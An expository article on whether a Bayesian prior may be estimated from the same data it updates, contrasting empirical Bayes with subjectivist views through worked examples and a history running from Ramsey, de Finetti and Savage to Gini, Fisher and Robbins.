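# Empirical Bayes and traditional Bayes: may a prior be estimated from the data it is meant to update?

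## Priors, posteriors and two ways of estimating a prior

Bayesian statistics uses probability to describe uncertainty about an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a drug or the accident rate of a driver. An analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the quantity's possible values, chosen before considering the data at hand. Bayes' rule, a theorem that both sides of the dispute accept, combines the prior with the data to give a second distribution, the posterior.

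Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. Strict subjectivists hold that a prior states what a person believed before seeing the data, so it cannot be estimated from those data. Empirical Bayesians do estimate it from the data, usually when the data cover many similar cases. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) restates the objection, which it traces to the British statistician Dennis Lindley, that empirical Bayesians use the same data twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it, and then compute the posterior as if they had chosen the prior before seeing the data.

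### One measurement, worked through

Suppose the prior for an unknown quantity θ is a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Before any measurement, θ lies between −2 and 2 with probability of about 95 per cent. An instrument whose errors are also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, then gives a single reading of 2.

The prior has a height proportional to exp(−θ²/2) at each value of θ. The likelihood is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the reading that did occur, seen as a function of θ. Here it is proportional to exp(−(2 − θ)²/2), and it peaks at θ = 2, which statisticians therefore call the maximum likelihood value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves and divides by a constant:

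posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / marginal likelihood

The exponents add up to −θ²/2 − (2 − θ)²/2, which equals −(θ − 1)² − 1. As a function of θ, the product is therefore proportional to exp(−(θ − 1)²), a normal curve with mean 1 and variance 0.5. The posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the reading, and the posterior variance is half that of the prior or the reading.

It lands exactly halfway only because the two variances are equal. Write V for the variance of the data, A for the variance of the prior and M for the prior's mean. The prior mean then gets the weight

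B = V / (V + A)

and the posterior has mean (1 − B) × reading + B × M and variance V(1 − B). Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, calls B the shrinking coefficient, because it fixes how far the estimate moves, or shrinks, away from its own data. A vague prior with A = 9 gives B = 0.1 and a posterior mean of 1.8. A firm one with A = 0.25 gives B = 0.8 and a posterior mean of 0.4. Some texts use the letter the other way round: in Efron (2010), *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, B is the weight on the data.

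M and A are hyperparameters, numbers that fix the shape of the prior. They also fix the constant in Bayes' rule, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all values of θ, weighted by the prior. In the example, the reading is the sum of θ and an error, so before the measurement it has a normal distribution with mean M = 0 and variance V + A = 2. Its density at 2 is about 0.104.

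Within a single application of Bayes' rule, the marginal likelihood only makes the posterior add up to one, but it can also be used to compare priors. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, explain that if observations arrive one after another, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood equals the sum of the scores that a forecaster with this prior would earn by predicting each observation from those before it. A high marginal likelihood therefore means that the prior predicted well, which suggests choosing the values of M and A that maximize the marginal likelihood.

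### Earlier data, parallel cases and tuning

A prior that comes from earlier, separate data is uncontroversial. Bradley Efron, a Stanford statistician and one of the main developers of empirical Bayes, describes ordinary Bayesian inference in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (2019) as the case where past experience has already provided the distribution of the unknown. Suppose the instrument gives a second reading of the same θ, again 2. The posterior from the first reading, with mean 1 and variance 0.5, becomes the prior. B is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, and the new posterior has mean 4/3 and variance 1/3. The variance should fall, because two readings carry more information than one.

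Someone who mistakenly entered the first reading twice would get the same 4/3 and 1/3 from half the evidence. The phrase "using the data twice" suggests this error. The name "empirical Bayes" covers two practices, and whether the error occurs, and how badly, depends on which one is meant.

The original way of estimating a prior from data applies to an ensemble, a set of parallel cases that each have their own unknown quantity and their own data. Robbins (1956), who gave the method its name, assumed in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* that the same estimation problem keeps recurring and that each new unknown is drawn from one fixed distribution, which the experimenter does not know. Efron and Hastie (2016), in *Empirical Bayes*, use the example of a car insurer with 9,461 policy holders, each with an unknown accident rate. The distribution of these rates is a fact about the insurer's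 customers, whatever anybody believes about it. It is the prior for any single customer, and a year's claims (7,840 customers made none, 1,317 made one, and so on) carry information about it.

Frequentists, who judge a method by its performance over repeated use, ordinarily imagine repeating a study with the same value of the unknown each time. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) instead describes a series of experiments, each with its own value.

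The other practice, called "tuning" here, involves a single unknown and no ensemble. A statistician picks a family of priors for θ, perhaps all the normal distributions, but finds it hard to choose M and A from background knowledge, and so sets them to the values that maximise the marginal likelihood of the data. The statistician then updates this prior with the same data, using Bayes' rule. Rizzelli and colleagues call this "Empirical Bayes in Bayes" and describe it as common but questionable. Because θ is one constant, there is no population of θs whose distribution the data could reveal, and so, in their words, "no true prior".

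Petrone, Rizzelli and colleagues (2014) drew the same distinction ten years earlier in *Empirical Bayes methods in classical and Bayesian inference*. They regard estimating an ensemble's distribution as a frequentist method expressed in Bayesian terms. In tuning, by contrast, the prior can only express somebody's information about a fixed quantity, and a stricter Bayesian would put a hyperprior (a distribution over the prior's parameters) on M and A instead of estimating them. People still use tuning mostly because it saves computation and the work of specifying a prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) acknowledges this convenience but objects that tuning blurs the distinction between prior information and observed evidence.

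Some of the confusion comes from two uses of the name "empirical Bayes". Robbins reserved it for problems with a genuine distribution to estimate, but Efron admits in a 2010 chapter that he and Morris "hijacked" it in 1973 for a wider group of shrinkage methods.

### What happens when one reading picks its own prior

Tuning a prior to a single reading shows why the distinction matters. Giordano (2023), in *Can you use data to choose your prior?*, works through the case where the statistician chooses both M and A to fit the earlier reading of 2. The marginal distribution of the reading is normal with mean M and variance 1 + A. For any A, its density at 2 is highest when M = 2. With M = 2, a larger A only spreads probability away from the reading, so the best-fitting A is 0. The table gives the marginal likelihood and the resulting posterior for five choices of prior.

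| Prior mean M | Prior variance A | Marginal likelihood of the reading | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.121 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.282 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.380 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.399 | 2 | 0 |

The winning prior, in the last row, is degenerate, meaning that it puts all its probability on a single value, so the posterior is identical to it. A statistician who follows the procedure ends up certain that θ is exactly 2 after one reading from an instrument with a standard error of 1. Even if a thousand further readings averaged 5, the statistician would remain certain, because Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities and so cannot raise a probability of zero.

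This result holds without assuming normality. For any prior, the marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood over θ, weighted by the prior. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, and it equals that value only if all the weight falls there. The likelihood is largest at the maximum likelihood value, so if the statistician may choose any prior, the best-fitting one puts all its weight on that value (or splits it among several such values, if they tie).

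More data about the same θ does not solve the problem either. A hundred readings make the likelihood narrower, but the argument about averages still applies. Petrone and colleagues state the result for any family of single-peaked priors in which one hyperparameter shifts the curve and another stretches it. The fitted prior then puts all its probability on the maximum likelihood value of θ, and they advise against fitting such families this way.

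The extreme prior is still useful as a bound. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage used it to find how strongly a reading could ever count against the hypothesis that θ is exactly 0. In a passage quoted in Pratt (1987), *Comment*, they imagined the rival prior concentrated entirely at the observed value, "the place most favored by the data". No other prior could make the evidence against zero stronger. For a reading two standard errors from zero, the ratio of the likelihood at zero to the likelihood at the observed value is exp(−2), so the evidence against zero is at most about 7 to 1. Pratt remarks that most people who care about such things find a prior that depends on the data unpalatable.

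Fixing one hyperparameter beforehand prevents the worst outcome, though the results can still look odd. If the statistician fixes A at 1 and fits only M, the posterior has mean 2 and variance 0.5, half the variance of the instrument, even though the reading is the only thing anyone has learnt. Giordano suggests fixing the prior variance A at some large value. With A = 100 the posterior variance is 0.99 and the answer hardly differs from the raw measurement, so the fitting is harmless but seems to achieve little.

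Suppose instead that the statistician fixes M at 0 and fits only A. The best-fitting A is the square of the reading minus V, or zero if that is negative. A reading of 2 gives A = 3. A reading of 0.5 gives A = 0, which leaves the statistician certain that θ is 0. If θ really does equal the fixed mean, that certainty is correct, but only by luck. Petrone and colleagues analyse this version for any number of readings and find that, in this case, the chance of fitting A = 0 does not fall to zero as data accumulate. With normal errors of known variance, it stays at about 68 per cent, the chance that a normal variable falls within one standard deviation of its mean.

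Giordano concludes that the analyst must restrict the class of priors before the data come in, and that this restriction is itself a prior judgement, so tuning does not remove the need for one. Morris had already sorted the schools of statistics by how wide a class of priors they allow. Textbook Bayesian inference allows exactly one prior, frequentist theory corresponds to a class that contains every point prior, and empirical Bayes is most interesting somewhere between. The collapse happens at the frequentist end of this scale. Choosing the best-fitting point prior is maximum likelihood estimation, so tuning over any class that contains every point prior gives the maximum likelihood estimate without its margin of error.

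### Why many parallel cases change the situation

Suppose the statistician has one reading of each of a thousand unknowns, all from the same instrument, and the readings have mean 0 and variance 2. The instrument's errors account for a variance of 1, so the other 1 must come from differences among the unknowns. The readings therefore support a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the same prior the worked example assumed, and a case with a reading of 2 again gets a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The estimated prior does not collapse to a point, because a single point cannot match a thousand different readings. The marginal likelihood of the whole set is a product over the cases, and with M at 0 it is more than 10⁶⁶ times higher at A = 1 than at A = 0. If the readings had varied only as much as the instrument's errors, A = 0 would have been a reasonable estimate, since the unknowns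 would then appear to be all alike. Robbins also mentions this favourable case.

The objection that the data are used twice is also much weaker here. Any one case contributes about a thousandth of the information about the prior, and the other 999 contribute the rest, so the method is close to the uncontested practice of using separate data. Efron's 2010 chapter describes it this way, with the statistician learning about case 1 from the other cases as if they had been observed first. This assumes that the other cases are relevant to case 1, which Efron and Hastie say the statistician has to take on faith.

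A prior can be estimated more accurately from more readings. With a thousand readings, the estimate of A in the example has a standard error of about 0.09. With ten, the standard error is about 0.9, nearly as large as A itself, so an estimate of zero would not be surprising. Efron's 2019 paper measured the loss in an example with 1,500 unknowns in two clusters, each with one reading of variance 1. Using each reading as its own estimate gives an average squared error of 1. Knowing exactly how the unknowns are distributed would reduce the error to 0.563, and a prior estimated from the readings reduced it to 0.571. With only 150 unknowns, the estimated prior gave an error of about 0.64. Even Polson and colleagues, who would prefer a hyperprior throughout, accept that the estimated prior gives nearly the fully Bayesian answer when there are many groups and modest noise within each. They warn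 that with few groups and a lot of noise, the resulting uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong.

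## The prior as belief held before the data, 1926 to 1963

Lindley's objection depends on the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, measured by the bets that person would accept. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out this view in 1926. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached it independently soon afterwards, and the American statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of statistics on it in 1954. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, recounts that Ramsey asked how people should make decisions under uncertainty and deduced, from a few assumptions about reasonable choices, that their uncertainties must follow the rules of probability. Hardly anyone pursued this idea until Savage asked the same question.

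### Probability as a price

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A person's probability of heads is the price at which he or she would be equally ready to buy or sell the ticket. Someone who prices this ticket and a matching one for tails at 0.60 each would pay 1.20 for the pair. The pair always pays 1, so the buyer loses 0.20 however the coin lands. Such a sure loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, showed that people avoid every Dutch book if and only if their prices obey the rules of probability. This property is called coherence.

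At a two-day meeting of statisticians in London in July 1959, Savage described an idealised, perfectly coherent person who never gives thirteen pence for a shilling (a coin worth twelve) and never makes a set of bets that must lose. Nobody is like that, but he thought real people would wish to be. He concluded that anyone who forms an opinion from data must combine the data with "the opinions that we had before it was gathered". The proceedings were published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962).

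De Finetti's result concerns prices that a person quotes at one moment. A separate question is whether it also governs how those prices should change when data arrive. A coin with only two possible biases is enough to examine this question.

### The two-bias coin

A coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and an agent gives each bias a probability of 0.5. The agent's probability of heads is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the probability that the bias is 0.8 and the coin lands heads is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

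Before the toss, the agent also quotes a price for a conditional ticket, "bias 0.8, given heads". If the coin lands heads, the ticket pays 1 if the bias is 0.8 and nothing if it is 0.2. If the coin lands tails, the buyer's money is returned. The coherent price is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80, which is also the posterior probability given by Bayes' rule. Any other price allows a Dutch book before the toss. If the agent would pay 0.90, for example, a bettor could sell the agent this ticket, buy a ticket on "heads and bias 0.8" for 0.40, and sell nine tenths of a ticket on heads for 0.45. The bettor would gain 0.05 in every case.

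So far the agent is coherent. Now the coin lands heads, and the agent replaces the 50–50 prior with the one that fits the toss best. That prior puts all its probability on a bias of 0.8, because this gives heads a probability of 0.8, where the old prior gave it 0.5. Bayes' rule cannot change a prior that is already certain, so the agent prices "bias 0.8" at 1.00. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have priced "bias 0.2" at 1.00.

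A bettor who knows this habit can exploit it. Before the toss, the bettor buys two conditional tickets at 0.80 each, one on "bias 0.8, given heads" and one on "bias 0.2, given tails". If the coin lands heads, the agent refunds the 0.80 for the tails ticket and buys back the heads ticket for 1.00. If it lands tails, the agent refunds the heads ticket and buys back the tails ticket at the same prices. Either way, the bettor gains 0.20, and nobody needs to find out the coin's bias.

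No single prior could have produced both posteriors. If the prior probability of bias 0.8 is p, Bayes' rule gives it a probability after heads of

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

which equals 1 only if p = 1. Certainty of bias 0.2 after tails requires p = 0. The agent's two posteriors would be right for a different coin, one that always lands heads if it favours heads and always lands tails if it favours tails. With the actual coin, one toss in five is misleading, and an agent who tunes the prior to the toss behaves as if this never happened.

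### An agent who announced no prices

The bettor can profit only if the agent quoted conditional prices before the toss, or quoted prices for "heads" and for "heads and bias 0.8", from which the bettor can build the conditional ticket. The agent must also be willing to trade again after the toss, and the bettor must know in advance how the price will move.

An empirical Bayesian can reply that the Dutch book argument does not apply. Robbins's experimenter does not know the distribution of the unknowns and never claimed to believe in a 50–50 prior, so there was no ticket to buy before the data arrived. A Dutch book needs two sets of prices that disagree, and the empirical Bayesian quotes only one set, after seeing the data. Those prices are coherent because they come from a posterior computed from an ordinary probability distribution.

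That reply answers the charge of sure loss, but another of de Finetti's arguments, which Lindley describes, still applies to the coin. It uses penalties instead of bets. A forecaster states a number x for an event and receives a penalty of (x − 1)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. Suppose the event is "the bias is 0.8", and the coin does have that bias. The tuner states 1 after heads, for a penalty of 0, and states 0 after tails, for a penalty of 1. Tails comes up one time in five, so the tuner's average penalty is 0.20. A forecaster who keeps the 50–50 prior states 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails, for an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the bias is 0.2, the averages are the same. The tuner therefore does worse on average whichever bias the coin has, and this result doesn't depend on announced prices or on the 50–50 prior being true.

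With many coins, the bettor's gain falls from 0.20 to almost nothing. Suppose an agent has 1,000 coins, each with bias 0.2 or 0.8, tosses each once, and estimates the share of 0.8 coins from the share of heads. If about half of the first 999 coins land heads, the estimated share is one half, and the agent sets a price of 0.80 on a bet that the last coin has bias 0.8, given that it lands heads. After it lands heads, the agent adds that toss to the estimate, and the price rises to about 0.8005, so the bettor gains only 0.0005. The agent is still incoherent, but by too little to notice in practice.

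*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an online forum post, argues that coherence is brittle because a person either has it or lacks it, and being nearly Bayesian does not count. But the size of the sure loss is informative, as the two cases above show, and it is small for an empirical Bayesian with a large ensemble. The post also argues that coherence matters less than whether a method approaches the truth as data accumulate and whether events that it gives a probability of 95 per cent happen about 95 per cent of the time. A person can fail both tests without being open to a Dutch book, for instance by being firmly and consistently wrong.

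### Doubts about bets over time

Some philosophers reject the step from conditional prices today to actual prices tomorrow. The argument for it, which David Lewis supplied after the period covered here, shows that someone's earlier and later prices disagree. It does not show which of the two is wrong, or that changing one's mind is always a mistake. A person who expects to forget tonight's dinner knows that next year's probabilities for it will differ from today's, and a bettor could profit from that, but few people would call forgetting irrational.

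The subjectivist faces a harder case when the data discredit every hypothesis on the list. Suppose the agent tosses the two-bias coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. This result is equally improbable under either bias, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities at 50–50. But a bias of 0.8 should give about 80 heads, and 50 is more than seven standard deviations below that. Anyone sensible would drop both hypotheses and consider a fair coin. The prior gave a fair coin no probability, so to consider one the agent must abandon the prior after seeing the data.

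Statisticians at the London meeting argued about how to allow for hypotheses nobody had yet thought of. Lindley said that posterior probabilities are conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far, and that statisticians would add a brilliant new one if somebody proposed it. Maurice Bartlett, a British statistician who preferred to treat probabilities as frequencies, objected that its prior probability would then be zero one day and non-zero the next. Lindley answered that he had held back a small probability ε for hypotheses nobody had thought of. George Barnard, another British statistician, pointed out that ε might be anything up to 1. Savage also wanted to include a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", though he admitted that the probability of the data under it would be very vague.

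Reserving some prior probability for unknown hypotheses keeps the subjectivist formally coherent, but it does not determine how to divide that probability once a new hypothesis appears. In practice, people decide this after looking at the data. Later statisticians adopted this practice as a principle and treated the prior as part of a model that data can contradict.

Subjectivists also have a reason to be cautious about such revisions that does not depend on betting. Savage said the serious defects of his own concept were vagueness and "temptation to dishonesty", and that people find it harder to say honestly what they would have bet once they know the facts. He discussed the custom of using part of the data to suggest ideas and the rest to confirm them, which guards against hindsight. But he found little good advice on how to divide the data.

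### Exchangeability

Statisticians often speak of an "unknown probability", such as the unknown bias of a coin, or of an "unknown distribution" from which cases come. This seems awkward for subjectivists, who hold that probabilities are degrees of belief, since people can presumably find out their own. De Finetti resolved the difficulty with exchangeability. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Guide to the Bruno de Finetti Papers, 1924-2000*, exchangeability connected subjective probability with traditional statistical procedures.

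A person regards a series of tosses as exchangeable if any sequence of heads and tails seems exactly as probable as the same results in another order. With the two-bias coin and the 50–50 prior, the four possible results of two tosses have these probabilities:

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Heads, tails | 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 0.16 |
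| Tails, heads | 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Tails, tails | 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 | 0.34 |

The order of the tosses makes no difference, but they are not independent. Heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, and two heads raise it to about 0.76 on the third. The agent learns from experience just by using these probabilities.

De Finetti's theorem runs in the opposite direction. It starts with a person who has opinions only about sequences of tosses and says nothing about any bias. If this person regards a potentially endless series as exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution F over numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that, for every sequence of n tosses with k heads,

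P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

The person therefore has the same opinions as someone who believes in an unknown bias θ with prior F. θ can be read as the long-run share of heads, and F as the person's opinion about that share. In the example, F puts half its weight on 0.2 and half on 0.8.

The series must be potentially endless. Suppose an urn contains one red and one black ball, and somebody draws both, one after the other. "Red, black" and "black, red" each have probability 0.5, so the draws are exchangeable. But two reds are impossible, and no mixture of biases can rule them out while giving each draw an even chance of being red.

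The same idea applies to an ensemble of coins. Suppose a mint produces good batches, in which 90 per cent of coins have bias 0.8 towards heads and the rest have bias 0.2, and bad batches, in which these proportions are reversed. An agent thinks the two types of batch equally likely and takes two coins from one batch, so the probability that the first coin has bias 0.8 is 0.5. The agent then tosses the second coin, which lands heads. Heads has probability 0.74 in a good batch and 0.26 in a bad one, so the probability that the batch is good rises to 0.74. The probability that the first coin has bias 0.8 therefore rises to 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 0.69. If the first coin also lands heads, this probability rises to 0.90, compared with 0.80 for someone who considered that coin alone.

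The agent has learnt about an unknown distribution, and has learnt about one coin by tossing another, without estimating a prior. Every step applied Bayes' rule to opinions that the agent held before the first toss, so no bettor could guarantee a profit from it. The opinion about batches is a hyperprior, and John Deely and Lindley contrasted this approach with Robbins's in 1981. The subjectivist must state in advance what kinds of batch there might be and how probable each is. Judging the coins exchangeable is also a prior opinion, and someone who had noticed a different mint's mark on one of them would not hold it.

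### The likelihood principle

In his lecture, Savage drew another consequence from Bayes' rule. The data enter the rule only through the likelihood, and any constant factor in the likelihood cancels, so two data sets with proportional likelihoods must lead to the same posterior. Savage called this the likelihood principle and credited Barnard and R. A. Fisher with first proposing it to statisticians, on other grounds.

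In Savage's example, an experimenter examines 100 flies and finds that 6 have red eyes. The plan may have been to look at 100 flies, or to continue until the sixth red-eyed one turned up. If λ is the proportion of red-eyed flies in the population, the probability of the result under either plan is a constant times λ⁶(1 − λ)⁹⁴. The constant is about 1.19 billion for the first plan and 71.5 million for the second, but it does not depend on λ, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion about λ in both cases. Standard methods treat the two plans differently. For example, Bartlett noted that the unbiased estimate of λ (the one that is right on average over repetitions of the experiment) is 6/100 under the first plan and 5/99 under the second.

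By the same reasoning, it should not matter if the experimenter stopped because the results looked good. Peter Armitage, a medical statistician, thought this counted against Bayesian methods. If a man stops once he is far enough from his hypothesis, he told Savage, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Savage replied with the example of an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Each red ball drawn, with replacement, multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the mostly red urn by 3, and each black ball divides it by 3. To get a ratio above 10, an experimenter must at some point have drawn three more red balls than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that this ever happens is 1/27. In general, the chance of ever reaching a ratio of 10 in favour of a false hypothesis is at most one in ten.

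The guarantee fails if the statistician fits the prior after seeing the data. Suppose the readings are normal with a true mean of 0, and the rival hypothesis always sets the mean at the value that fits the data best. The likelihood ratio in favour of the rival is then exp(t²/2), where t is the distance of the average from 0 in standard errors, and it reaches 10 when t reaches 2.15. An experimenter who keeps taking readings is certain to pass that threshold, or any other, eventually. David Cox, a British statistician who was sceptical of Savage's programme, observed that the Bayesian argument needs a prior fixed independently of the number of readings.

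The likelihood principle does not by itself forbid tuning the prior. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant multiplies every prior's marginal likelihood by the same constant, so the best-fitting prior stays the same. A statistician who tunes by marginal likelihood would therefore treat both plans for the flies alike. The case against tuning is that it violates coherence and gives poor results when there is only one unknown.

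### Stable estimation

Savage's critics doubted that people could state their priors accurately enough for any of this to be useful. His best answer was that they often do not need to. He called this idea precise measurement in the lecture, and in 1963 he published a fuller treatment with the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman under the name stable estimation.

Savage asked his audience to imagine holding a potato whose weight they needed to know. Few people could write down a prior for it, but most would agree that their prior density varies by only a few per cent over any 10-gram interval between 100 and 300 grams, and that it is nowhere more than, say, 1,000 times its lowest value in that range. They then weigh the potato on a balance with a standard error of 1 gram, and the balance reads 174.3 grams.

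Less than one millionth of the area under the likelihood curve lies more than 5 grams from the reading, so even a prior 1,000 times higher there than near the reading gives that region a posterior probability of less than 0.001. Within 5 grams of the reading, the prior is almost flat and barely alters the shape of the likelihood. The posterior is therefore close to a normal curve with mean 174.3 and standard deviation 1 for anyone whose prior meets the two conditions.

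Suppose two people have normal priors for the weight, one with a mean of 150 grams and a standard deviation of 40, the other with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 60. After the weighing, their posterior means nearly agree, at 174.28 and 174.32. With a crude balance whose standard error is 50 grams, the same reading would leave them at about 159 and 205. Savage accepted that a small or crude sample can leave people in a quandary, and thought that the exactness of any method's answer in such cases is a pretense.

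The conditions can also fail with a good balance. If you weighed a potato yesterday and suspect that this is the same one, your prior has a sharp peak, and the argument does not apply. It fails too when the question is whether a quantity is exactly zero. Savage's example was King Hiero, who wants to know whether his goldsmiths have adulterated his crown. The final odds of innocence are the initial odds multiplied by

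φ(t) / (σ π(x))

where φ is the standard normal density, σ is the standard error, x is the measurement, t is x/σ, and π(x) is the king's prior density at x if there has been cheating. Take a measurement two standard errors from zero, with σ = 1. If the king spreads his prior for cheating evenly from −10 to 10, the factor is about 1.1 and the measurement hardly matters. If he spreads it from −100 to 100, the factor is about 11 in favour of the goldsmiths. More precise measurement does not remove this dependence on π.

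Stable estimation therefore narrows the dispute, because where it holds, nearly all priors give the same answer and there is no reason to estimate one. Empirical Bayes is attractive where each case has too little data for stable estimation, as with a driver who has one year of claims. Savage listed as open the problem in which the number of unknowns is unlimited and the data can measure only a few functions of them precisely. The overall distribution of the unknowns in an ensemble is the kind of thing such data can measure.

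### Introspection or records

Several speakers in London were still not persuaded that a prior should come from introspection. Egon Pearson, who with Jerzy Neyman had founded the dominant theory of hypothesis testing, said that he and Neyman had considered priors but given them up because they could rarely assign numbers to them with confidence. They had too much to take into account, including opinions about whether the errors were normal and the data homogeneous. Cox complained that the answers would vary between people, and for the same person over time. Savage replied that scientists should publish their observations fully enough for readers to form their own opinions.

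I. J. Good, a British statistician sympathetic to Savage, suggested that people could find their priors by working backwards from imagined results. For example, the chance of correctly guessing forty cards in a row by luck, when each is equally likely to be any of five types, is 5⁻⁴⁰, or about 1 in 9 × 10²⁷. Anyone who would believe in extrasensory perception after seeing such a run must have given it a prior probability of at least roughly that size. Savage agreed that reasoning in this direction was as legitimate as the usual one. A subjectivist may therefore use imaginary data, but not real data, to settle on a prior. Good warned that people might start to doubt their original judgements if such a result really occurred, and he wanted them to think through the possibilities beforehand.

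Barnard made the objection that came closest to empirical Bayes. He supported wider use of Bayes' rule in industry, but he took a prior there to be a long-run frequency. A factory that inspects batches of goods can estimate the prior from its records of how many past batches were defective. The subjective theory, he said, "puts the emphasis in the wrong place" by suggesting introspection when the inspector ought to collect records. In his view a prior was a guess about a fact, and whoever guessed most accurately would make the best decisions. Gwilym Jenkins, in comments sent afterwards, considered a new product with no such records. He would start from the engineers' guesses and revise them as inspection results came in.

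## Robbins and priors estimated from many similar cases, 1911 to 1964

Barnard's inspector could look up how many past batches were defective. Most records are less direct. An insurer knows how many claims a driver made last year but not the driver's underlying accident rate, and one year's count is a poor guide to it. In the 1950s Herbert Robbins, an American mathematician and statistician, showed how to estimate such rates from the counts of many drivers without knowing how the rates are distributed. Others had already solved special cases of this problem.

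### Sons, butterflies and unseen words

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini estimated binomial rates, in this case a couple's probability of having a son. Gini (1911), in *Considerations on a Posteriori Probability*, asked how likely a couple with two sons and four daughters was to have a son next. A uniform prior for the couple's probability gives (2 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.375. Gini thought such priors "totally arbitrary" and turned to the records of other families. In Saxony between 1876 and 1885, families with three sons and four daughters outnumbered those with two sons and five daughters by 191 to 107. If birth order makes no difference, the seventh child was a son in 3/7 of the first group and a daughter in 5/7 of the second. The probability of a son is therefore

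(191 × 3/7) / (191 × 3/7 + 107 × 5/7) = 0.517

Gini then checked the answer using the records of 15,700 Saxon couples with two sons and four daughters. Of these couples, 53 per cent had a son next, so he suspected that the probability of a son changes from one birth to the next. Forcina, in *Gini's Early Investigation About the Distribution of Sexes in Human Births*, interprets the assumption about birth order as an early form of exchangeability. Gini tested this assumption against data, whereas de Finetti later treated exchangeability as a person's judgement.

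The British statistician R. A. Fisher estimated how catch rates vary between species. The naturalist Steven Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years, catching 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and wanted to know how many new species another year would bring. Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943) fitted a curve to these counts in *The relation between the number of species and the number of individuals*. Fisher assumed that the species' catch rates followed a gamma distribution, a two-parameter family of curves for positive quantities. Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie repeat the fit in *Empirical Bayes*, and their parameters imply about 47 new species.

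I. J. Good and George Toulmin later showed that the question can be answered without assuming a gamma distribution. Their estimate for one more year is 118/2 − 74/4 + 44/8 − …, or 45.2, with a standard error of 11.2. The estimate becomes unstable if the new period is longer than the old one.

Good credited some of these ideas to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. A simpler result is that the share of future catches belonging to unseen species is roughly the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total catch. Efron and Hastie apply it to Shakespeare, whose works contain 884,647 words, of which 14,376 occur only once. About 1.6 per cent of the words in a new text by him should therefore be words he used nowhere else. If Shakespeare wrote the 429-word poem found in the Bodleian Library and controversially attributed to him, it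 should contain about seven such words, and it contains nine.

### Unrelated problems solved together

Robbins's first contribution, in 1951, assumed no probability distribution for the unknowns. Suppose a statistician has one reading of each of 1,000 unrelated quantities, with a normal error of variance 1. Each quantity is either −1 or +1, and the statistician wants to classify them all with as few mistakes as possible. For a single quantity, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the standard best test uses the sign of the reading. It fails 15.9 per cent of the time, so about 159 of the 1,000 classifications will be wrong.

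Robbins also used the average of all the readings, X̄. The errors nearly cancel in the average, so if a share p of the quantities are +1, X̄ will be close to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The statistician can therefore estimate p by (1 + X̄)/2. If p is the prior probability of +1, Bayes' rule gives these odds in favour of +1 after a reading of x:

p/(1 − p) × exp(2x)

The odds favour +1 when x is greater than ½ log((1 − p)/p). Robbins replaced p in this cutoff with its estimate. If X̄ is −0.8, for example, the estimate of p is 0.1 and the cutoff rises from 0 to 1.10. A reading of 0.5 then counts as −1, even though its sign is positive.

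If one quantity in ten is +1, the number of mistakes falls from about 159 to about 70. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, reports that with a very large number of quantities, the error rate is 11 per cent when p, the share equal to +1, is 0.2 and 14 per cent when it is 0.3. There is no gain when p is one half. Having to estimate p raises the error rate only slightly, from 15.9 to 16.3 per cent with only 100 quantities, evenly split.

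The new rule makes fewer mistakes in total than the sign test, but more on the quantities that are +1. It misclassifies about 54 of those 100, compared with 16 for the sign test. Of the 900 that are −1, it misclassifies about 16 instead of 143. The new rule is better if every mistake counts equally, but a laboratory especially worried about missing a rare effective drug would not accept it.

Neyman also expected some people to find the rule "revolting" because, when it is applied to defect rates in deliveries of shoes, the decision about one manufacturer's shoes depends partly on how many defects inspectors find in its competitors' shoes.

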